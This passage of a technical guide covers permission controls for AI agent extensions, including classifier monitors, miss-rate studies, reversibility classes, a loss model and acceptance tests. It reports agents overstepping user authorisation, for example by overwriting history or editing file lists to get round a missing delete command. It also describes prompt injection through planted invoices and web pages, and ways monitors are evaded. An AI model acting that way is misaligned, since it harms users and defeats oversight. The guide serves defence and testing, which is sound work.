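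Even a prompt that shows the full command may not tell the user what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports, and in 31 of them the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

Auto mode deliberately gives its classifier a shortened transcript. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for read-only ones such as searches. Auto mode leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also leaves out tool results, which keeps out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email.

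The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

Before using its classifier, Claude Code applies the user's fixed rules, then allows reads and most file edits in the working directory. The remaining calls, including most calls to MCP servers, go to the classifier. Its first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no result. Only the calls it flags go to the second stage, a slower review with written reasoning.

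### Refusals and missing verdicts

When the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which can try a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve calls. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one passed.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. Repeated refusals end the main agent's turn, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The user can override a refusal, but only for that exact action, and the reviewing agent still checks the retry. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside monitoring system. If that system blocks the call, the agent stops and notifies the user, according to Microsoft's documentation.

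These products also need a policy for when no verdict arrives, either refusing the action (failing closed) or allowing it (failing open).

Claude Code fails closed, meaning that it doesn't approve an action if the classifier is overloaded or returns an answer that Claude Code can't interpret, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*. If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier, an interactive session asks the user instead. Copilot Studio fails open, so if the outside system doesn't respond within one second, "the agent assumes approval," according to Microsoft.

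Failing open keeps the agent working during an outage, and if delays are random, it lets few extra harmful calls through. A monitor that would catch 90% of harmful calls but misses the deadline on 1% of all calls still catches about 89%. But an attacker may be able to cause delays, perhaps with a very long message that slows the monitor. Teams using such a control should log every missed deadline and treat a cluster of them as a possible attack.

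### How often people stop a dangerous command

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request.

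To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands:

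| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell as sessions got longer, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline, called approval fatigue, fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

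The study probably exaggerates the gap. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Because Anthropic swapped only the text, the planted command may have been unrelated to the task, which would help a classifier that compares each call with the user's request. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to justify a new default. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if developers stopped three times as many such commands in their own projects, they would stop only 41% of them.

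The comparison is with typical users. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, it missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a test by another company, Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions never succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But they succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the checks off, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

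### Why miss rates range from 6% to 81%

Published miss rates for the classifier vary enormously:

| Test, all in 2026 | Harmful actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted dangerous commands (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, only the actions the classifier judged (April) | 91 | 70.3% |
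| Ambiguous requests, all actions (April) | 142 | 81.0% |

Anthropic ran the two March tests and also tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of those calls. The 17% figure is less certain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

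The April figures come from an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The simulated systems also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when someone else also had a job with that number. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which affected something the user hadn't authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

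Part of the gap between 17% and 81% exists because the test counted file edits in the working directory, which skip the classifier. These edits made up 51 of the 115 misses. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list of stored files instead. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review them through version control, but review may come too late if another program acts on the edited file immediately. Without these edits, the miss rate is still 70.3%.

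The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining gap. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Distinguishing them can require knowing who owns a job, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that contain this information. In their test, the classifier also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it judged, compared with 0.4% in ordinary use.

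Neither test shows what miss rate a team can expect in its own work. The independent test used a single model and simulated systems. A language model labeled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The classifier has also changed since April. It now runs on a newer model by default, and its rules specifically block changes to a shared computing cluster that would affect other users' jobs. But it still doesn't receive tool results, so it is probably still much better at recognizing dangerous commands than ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target.

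### What the check can catch in an extension

The person or classifier judges the tool call, not what the extension's code does after receiving it. In the postmark-mcp case, the agent's call was an ordinary email to the right person, so even a perfect reviewer would have approved it.

Scripts bundled with a skill have the same problem. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what a command does, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can examine the code, because writing the file was a tool call. If the script came with the skill, the classifier receives only the command that runs it.

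*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a possible remedy for coding agents. Its test set pairs dangerous tasks with safe ones that have the same request and command but run a harmless tool. Models that read only the command's text tended to block both versions. Caper, the system the paper proposes, blocked 1.0% of the safe versions and safely completed more of the dangerous tasks than any other approach tested. In the paper's analysis, giving the model a command's observed effects reduced both harm and false blocking. Observing effects is practical for file changes, which a system can hold back or undo, but nobody can observe the full effect of an email without sending it.

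A classifier is more useful when the extension's code is benign but an attacker has misled the agent. In the example of the leaked price list, Reyes asked only for an invoice to be filed, and the agent then tried to email an attachment to an outside address. That mismatch is a good reason to block the email. But the classifier might still allow it, because it would have no way to identify the attachment as Bolt's price list, and the address looked like one of Acme's.

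This protection depends on the user's messages being genuine. In tests for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call presented when the instruction was in the user's own message. An attacker who persuades a user to paste in a prompt could therefore get many actions approved. However, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders.

A team can reserve some decisions for a person. Claude Code always asks the user before it calls an MCP tool marked as requiring user interaction, even in auto mode. The invoice extension could use this marking for payments and leave filing to the classifier, so that people get only a few prompts, each about something important. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers who already divide decisions this way. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve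 emails or Slack messages, and an engineer at Gusto checks each call by hand when working on production systems. Gusto also sends its MCP traffic through a proxy with separate checks.

Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a security guarantee. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic responded to an outside vulnerability report by calling auto mode a best-effort classifier and saying the real boundaries were operating-system isolation and limits on outgoing network traffic.

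### How users weaken the checks

Frequent interruptions give people a reason to turn off a control. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. These reports don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because they cover only sessions that went wrong.

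Other users leave the prompts on but write rules to avoid most of them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing every command, since a Python program can do nearly anything the user can.

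Hosts can limit the damage from these choices. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. A project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode or the check-skipping mode, so downloading a project can't turn on either one. Administrators can also block the check-skipping mode for a whole organization.

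*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of judging each command. This could catch mistakes that are visible on the screen, but it won't reveal an extension that copies data in the background.

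## Choosing and testing controls for a given extension

No team can apply every control to every action. Frequent interruptions lead people to switch controls off, and frequent alarms leave analysts too little time to read each one. Choosing controls for each action makes more sense, since one extension may do things as different as saving a file and paying a supplier.

### Four questions for each action

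For each action an extension can take, the team should ask:

- Can we reverse the harm? If not, a control has to act before the action takes effect.
- Can a fixed rule separate good uses from bad ones? If not, a person or a classifier has to judge each case, or the team has to check the results afterwards.
- How soon would someone notice misuse? Harm that nobody notices keeps growing.
- What would a wrong refusal cost? A rule that often stops real work won't last.

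For the invoice extension, with payments added to its grant, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Reversible? | Would a fixed rule work? | When would someone notice? | Cost of a wrong refusal | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact an unlisted host | Not once data has left | Yes | Perhaps never | Almost none | Block it in the sandbox |
| Email a supplier | No | For the recipient, not the contents | When a supplier complains | A late message | Allow listed recipients, and have a person approve others |
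| Save an attachment | Yes, from an earlier version | For the directory, not the contents | When someone opens the file | A few minutes | Enforce the directory and keep earlier versions |
| Enter an invoice total | Yes, until someone relies on it | No | At the monthly reconciliation | A delay to every invoice | Record it, and check a sample against the invoices each day |
| Pay a supplier | Rarely | For the account and amount, not for whether the invoice is genuine | Weeks later | A late fee | Enforce an account list and a limit, and have a person approve |

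If an action could cause irreversible harm that no rule can identify, and nobody has time to approve each case, the team should leave that action out of the extension's permissions and have an employee do it.

Slow discovery can also make reversible harm permanent. If the host keeps earlier versions of files for 30 days and the team checks its totals every quarter, the correct version of a damaged file may be gone before anyone looks for it.

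### What counts as reversible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Act alone | List the messages in the invoice folder |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
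| R2 | A further step makes up for the action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Place an order with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or an outside process | Ask every time | Change who can open the shared directory |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | Email a price list to an outsider |

R1 requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can restore it without a person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

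Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. About 62% had no outside effect and 21% were irreversible. The irreversible tools made up 57% of the 203 that change something, so a team shouldn't count on repairing mistakes later. The researchers wrote these draft labels with AI assistance. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, also with AI suggestions, only half of the new ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class.

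A tool's own labels are not a reliable basis for choosing its controls. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but a malicious server can mislabel its tools. Even with ordinary servers, relying on these hints would have let 20 of 481 tools run without the approval that Waghmare and Sufi's labels required.

The classes also assume that a tool does only what the agent requests. A mail reader belongs in R0 even if its code secretly sends every message to the tool's developer. A team that doesn't trust a tool's code needs a sandbox, whatever the tool's class.

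An undo command can itself cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A merge kept the colleague's change if it was in a separate paragraph, but stopped and left the file alone if both edits were on the same line. For the finance team, restoring the whole shared directory to Monday's version would delete everything colleagues filed on Tuesday, so the team should restore individual files and check each for later edits.

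*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning recovery before deployment and describing it in terms of consequences, since reverting a local file doesn't retract a release. Actions that are harder to repair should get more review beforehand. Teams may have to build the recovery themselves, because *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

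Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that treats every write as needing approval. It did better on attacks, stopping for approval at all 29 harmful actions the researchers could identify, while the simple rule stopped at 18. It stopped at the other 11 because it treats web requests as a possible way to send data out. To reduce prompts, a team needs fixed rules for common cases, such as a list of approved recipients.

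### A simple model of expected loss

A small calculation can show whether enforcement or monitoring matters more for a given harm. The model below is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions, not measurements. Let p be the yearly chance of misuse, b the share of misuse that enforcement blocks, L the immediate loss, r the loss per hour, and T the number of hours until someone stops it. Then

expected yearly loss = p(1 − b)(L + rT)

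Suppose that p = 0.02, or one incident every 50 years, and r = $1,000. Without monitoring, misuse continues for 240 hours, or ten days. Monitoring cuts that to 4 hours.

In the first case, the extension leaks confidential supplier prices. The immediate loss is $200,000, and enforcement blocks 80% of leaks because most of them use an unlisted address. In the second case, the extension slowly corrupts files it is allowed to edit, for instance by entering wrong totals. The immediate loss is $1,000, and enforcement blocks 10% of these changes because nearly all of them are within the grant.

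| Expected yearly loss | Data leak | Slow corruption |
|---|---|---|
| No control | $8,800 | $4,820 |
| Monitoring only | $4,080 | $100 |
| Enforcement only | $1,760 | $4,338 |
| Both | $816 | $90 |

For example, the figure for a leak with monitoring only is 0.02 × ($200,000 + $1,000 × 4) = $4,080.

Enforcement is the better single control against the leak, and monitoring is far better against the corruption. Monitoring reduces only the loss that builds up over time. In the leak, $200,000 is lost immediately, so even instant detection would leave an expected loss of $4,000 a year. In the corruption case, $240,000 of the $241,000 loss builds up before anyone notices.

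More generally, if monitoring reduces the delay from T₀ to T₁, monitoring alone beats enforcement alone when

b < r(T₀ − T₁) / (L + rT₀)

The right-hand side is the share of the loss that faster detection avoids, about 54% for the leak and 98% for the corruption. If enforcement blocked only half of leaks, monitoring would be the better single control even for leaks. That is realistic, since AgentBox stopped only 8 of the 14 servers in its tests.

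The table also shows how much a second control saves. If the team already monitors for corruption, adding enforcement saves another $10 a year, which wouldn't pay for writing the rule. If it already enforces limits against leaks, adding monitoring saves another $944 a year, slightly less than the yearly cost of one false alarm a week, assuming each takes an analyst 20 minutes at $60 an hour.

### What the model leaves out

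The model assumes that monitoring always works. If monitoring misses half of all incidents, the average delay is 122 hours and the expected loss from corruption rises from $100 to $2,460, still well below the $4,338 for enforcement alone.

If a rule wrongly refuses ten actions a week and each takes an employee ten minutes to sort out, the refusals also cost about $5,200 a year at $60 an hour. When monitoring is already in place, adding enforcement saves only $3,264 a year in leak losses, so this rule would cost more than it saves. The team should fix the rule before concluding that enforcement isn't worthwhile.

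Losses rarely grow at a steady rate. If an extension leaks all its invoices in an hour, the loss from the leak stops growing, while the loss from corrupted files may rise sharply when the last good backup expires. T ends when the extension stops, so it excludes the weeks the team may then need to correct the files.

The formula treats the two controls as independent, but they can fail together, because a program that escapes its sandbox may also be able to stop local logging. They can also help each other, as when a blocked connection alerts the team to a malicious extension.

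Finally, without controls, leaks cost an average of $8,800 a year, but a single leak costs $440,000, which could bankrupt a small company. Such a company might reasonably pay more for enforcement than the average loss alone would justify.

### The case for containment

*Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, by the security company CertiK, argues that platforms rely too much on reviewing skills and too little on limiting what those skills can do. CertiK examined ClawHub's review process as it stood in March 2026. One scanning rule flagged code that both read environment variables and used the network, but small rewrites with the same effect got past it. ClawHub also used a language model instructed to look for mismatches between what a skill claimed to do and what it did. CertiK expected this review to be weaker at finding an exploitable bug in code that looked normal.

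To test this, CertiK published a web-search skill with such a bug. ClawHub's review rated it suspicious, while VirusTotal's result was still pending. The skill still installed without a meaningful warning, and CertiK used the bug to run a command on the host computer. The command only opened the calculator, but an attacker could have run any other command.

CertiK concludes that a platform must assume some dangerous skills will pass review. It wants skills to run in a sandbox by default, with the host enforcing separate permissions for each skill at runtime. Scanning would still help filter out crude attacks. CertiK's doubts about scanning are more credible because it promotes its own skill scanner. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly warns that without isolation between a skill and the agent, installing a malicious skill gives it complete control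 of the agent's identity.

This is a strong argument for a sandbox around unknown code, especially because scanners' error rates vary so widely. But CertiK showed that review can fail and didn't measure how well containment would have worked. Containment works only if users leave it on, and CertiK notes that they will often turn off a sandbox that breaks too many skills. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* found that bad settings, including disabled sandboxes, were at least as risky as bugs in the code. A sandbox also does little to stop an extension from corrupting files it is supposed to edit.

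### The allied agencies' guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NSA announced on April 30, 2026, recommends a cautious mix of controls. The guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the NSA.

The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organizations should classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They should require a person's approval where a mistake would do serious harm, such as for deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could skip the check.

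Organizations should expand access in stages and be ready to reduce it after a failure. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains."

For the invoice extension, the team could start by granting permission to read invoices and save attachments, add email to listed suppliers later, and possibly never add payments. The guidance doesn't provide data on how well its measures work or what they cost. Its limit on sensitive tasks would also exclude much of what companies want agents to do, including most work with confidential invoices. But staged access is useful even for a team that accepts more risk, since it limits the loss while the team learns how the extension behaves.

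### Observing before restricting

Some teams prefer to watch an extension first and write narrow rules later. This is reasonable because nobody can list in advance everything a useful extension needs to do. Liu's grants, for example, blocked many writes that differed from the expected ones only in a date or title.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, lets a team set each rule at the gateway to ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. The gateway checks every request against both kinds of rule but enforces only the active ones. For LOG_ONLY rules, it records which requests they matched and how many decisions they would have changed.

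If that count stays at zero, turning on the rule shouldn't interrupt current work. If it rises, the team can check whether the affected requests were legitimate and adjust the rule. For rules that depend on a classifier's score, AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of real traffic before choosing a threshold. Turning on a rule takes a few seconds, and the team can switch it back to LOG_ONLY later.

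A rule in this mode doesn't protect anything. In the leak example, running without enforcement for three weeks while monitoring continues would add about $190 to the expected loss. That may be worth paying to avoid months of wrong refusals, but the figure is based on the yearly average risk, and a new extension could be much riskier in its first weeks.

The results can also mislead. A count of zero shows only that the rule wouldn't have blocked recent requests, and a rule that never blocks anything would produce the same count. Three weeks in May won't include the unusual payments a company makes at the end of the year. As with any baseline, thefts that began at installation will look normal.

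The finance team can enforce some rules while it tests others. It can block unlisted network addresses and unlisted payment accounts from the first day, because those rules are simple and the harm they prevent is hard to reverse. It can test a narrower rule in LOG_ONLY mode, such as a limit on how many messages the extension may read in an hour.

### How refusals and logs improve each other

A blocked action is often a better sign of trouble than an unusual but permitted one. An invoice extension has no reason to open a private key, so even one blocked attempt deserves attention. The NSA wants MCP logs to help detect authorization failures, and Red Hat, a software company, recommends watching for sudden increases in requests and for repeated failures.

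The response can be automatic. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, if the invoice extension tries to open a private key and is blocked, the host could also suspend the extension's access to email until someone has investigated. This is safer than the block alone, because an extension that has tried one forbidden action may also be misusing its permitted ones.

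Some refused attempts are not attacks. For example, the extension might try to contact its developer's website to check for updates, or the agent might misspell a directory name. The team can sort refused attempts into three groups: those that suggest malice, harmless ones that it should keep blocking, and legitimate work that the grant should allow.

The log can also help the team narrow the extension's permissions. Suppose that after 60 days it shows that the extension has emailed only 14 addresses and has never deleted a file. The team should check that each address belongs to a real supplier and compare the log with the mail provider's own records, since the gateway would have missed the extra recipient in the postmark-mcp case. It can then restrict email to those addresses and remove the permission to delete files.

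Widening a grant needs more care, because an attacker could trigger the same refusal repeatedly until a tired administrator adds an exception. Before allowing a refused action, the team should trace it to a request from an employee and confirm with that employee that the work requires it.

### An acceptance test

Before using an extension on real data, the team should test whether its controls work. Surapani and colleagues provide a checklist for this stage and want each answer backed by evidence, such as a log excerpt or test result. They think two of the questions lack good answers in most deployments. One is whether any permission depends on the model truthfully reporting its own intentions. The other is whether two tools that are each permitted could together reveal more than the task requires.

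The finance team can run its test in a copy of the real setup, with a fake mailbox, invented suppliers and a payment account that can't move money. It should begin with a normal week's work, because controls that refuse everything would pass every security test. After that, it can run five tests:

| Test | Passing result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt each forbidden action | Nothing changes at the target | A file appears outside the shared directory, or a message reaches an unlisted address |
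| Find the record of each refusal | The log names the extension, the version, the action and the rule | The action failed, but the log has no entry or only a general error |
| Withdraw access during a task | Later calls fail, including those with saved passwords | The task finishes normally, or an old password still works |
| Reconstruct a planted action | An investigator finds the extension, version, request and affected data | The investigator finds the action but can't determine what caused it |
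| Time the shutdown | The extension stops within the planned time | The alarm arrives quickly, but nobody acts on it until the next morning |

#### Attempting forbidden actions

To test the sandbox, the team should write a small test extension with the same grant and have its code attempt each forbidden action directly. It should try to open a file outside the shared directory, contact an unlisted host and read another program's passwords. Just asking the agent to do something forbidden isn't enough, because a cautious model may decline and leave the sandbox untested. The team should also send forbidden tool calls straight to the gateway.

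The team then needs to check the target of each action as well as the log. In AgentCore, someone could leave the whole set of rules in LOG_ONLY mode, which overrides each rule's own setting. The system would still report a decision to refuse a request, but the gateway would let the request through. The log alone might suggest that the control worked even though the message had reached the fake mailbox.

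One attempt per route is usually enough to test a fixed rule, because the same request should get the same result each time. A classifier needs many more attempts, because even if it blocks all 20 of 20 different attempts, its miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

#### Withdrawing access during a task

Surapani and colleagues describe a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries before that point must succeed, and one at 50 minutes must fail. The hard cases are a query already running when the user withdraws permission, and an agent that tries to reuse its saved password.

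For the invoice extension, the team could start a job that files 300 invoices and withdraw the grant after 100. It should decide in advance whether an action already in progress may finish, which is harmless for filing an invoice but not for making a payment. The team should also try the extension's old access token from another program, because the NSA warns that MCP doesn't specify how to revoke tokens. If the token still works, the team has stopped the program without revoking its access.

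#### Reconstructing a planted action

One employee hides an instruction in a fake invoice, causing the agent to send a dummy price list to a test address. A colleague who doesn't know about the instruction gets the test address and the logs, and investigates as if a supplier had complained. By Red Hat's standard, the investigation should reconstruct which user or session issued which prompt, which tool call followed, and what happened as a result.

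The colleague should also find the fake invoice that contained the instruction. If the log shows only that the agent sent an email, the records probably lack a shared identifier or a saved copy of what the agent read. If the colleague blames the wrong extension, the log may not distinguish between extensions that use the same password.

#### Timing the shutdown

The team can also use the planted action to measure response time. It should record when the action happened, when the alarm went off, when a person read it, when that person withdrew access, and when the extension's last action succeeded. The last of these matters most, because an extension may keep acting for a while after someone tries to stop it. Running the test on a Friday evening gives a more realistic result than running it on a quiet morning when everyone expects it.

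The team can then put the measured delay into the loss model. If stopping the extension takes 30 hours instead of 4, the expected yearly loss from slow corruption with monitoring alone rises from $100 to $620. The same delay raises the expected loss from a leak by only 13%, from $4,080 to $4,600. Faster alarms would help with corruption, but tightening the grant would help more with leaks.

If the extension fails a test that involves irreversible harm, the team shouldn't give the extension real data until they have fixed the control and repeated the test. After a less serious failure, the team could start with a smaller grant, such as permission to read invoices but not to send mail. They should repeat the relevant tests whenever the extension, the host or the grant changes, since a host update could turn off a sandbox.
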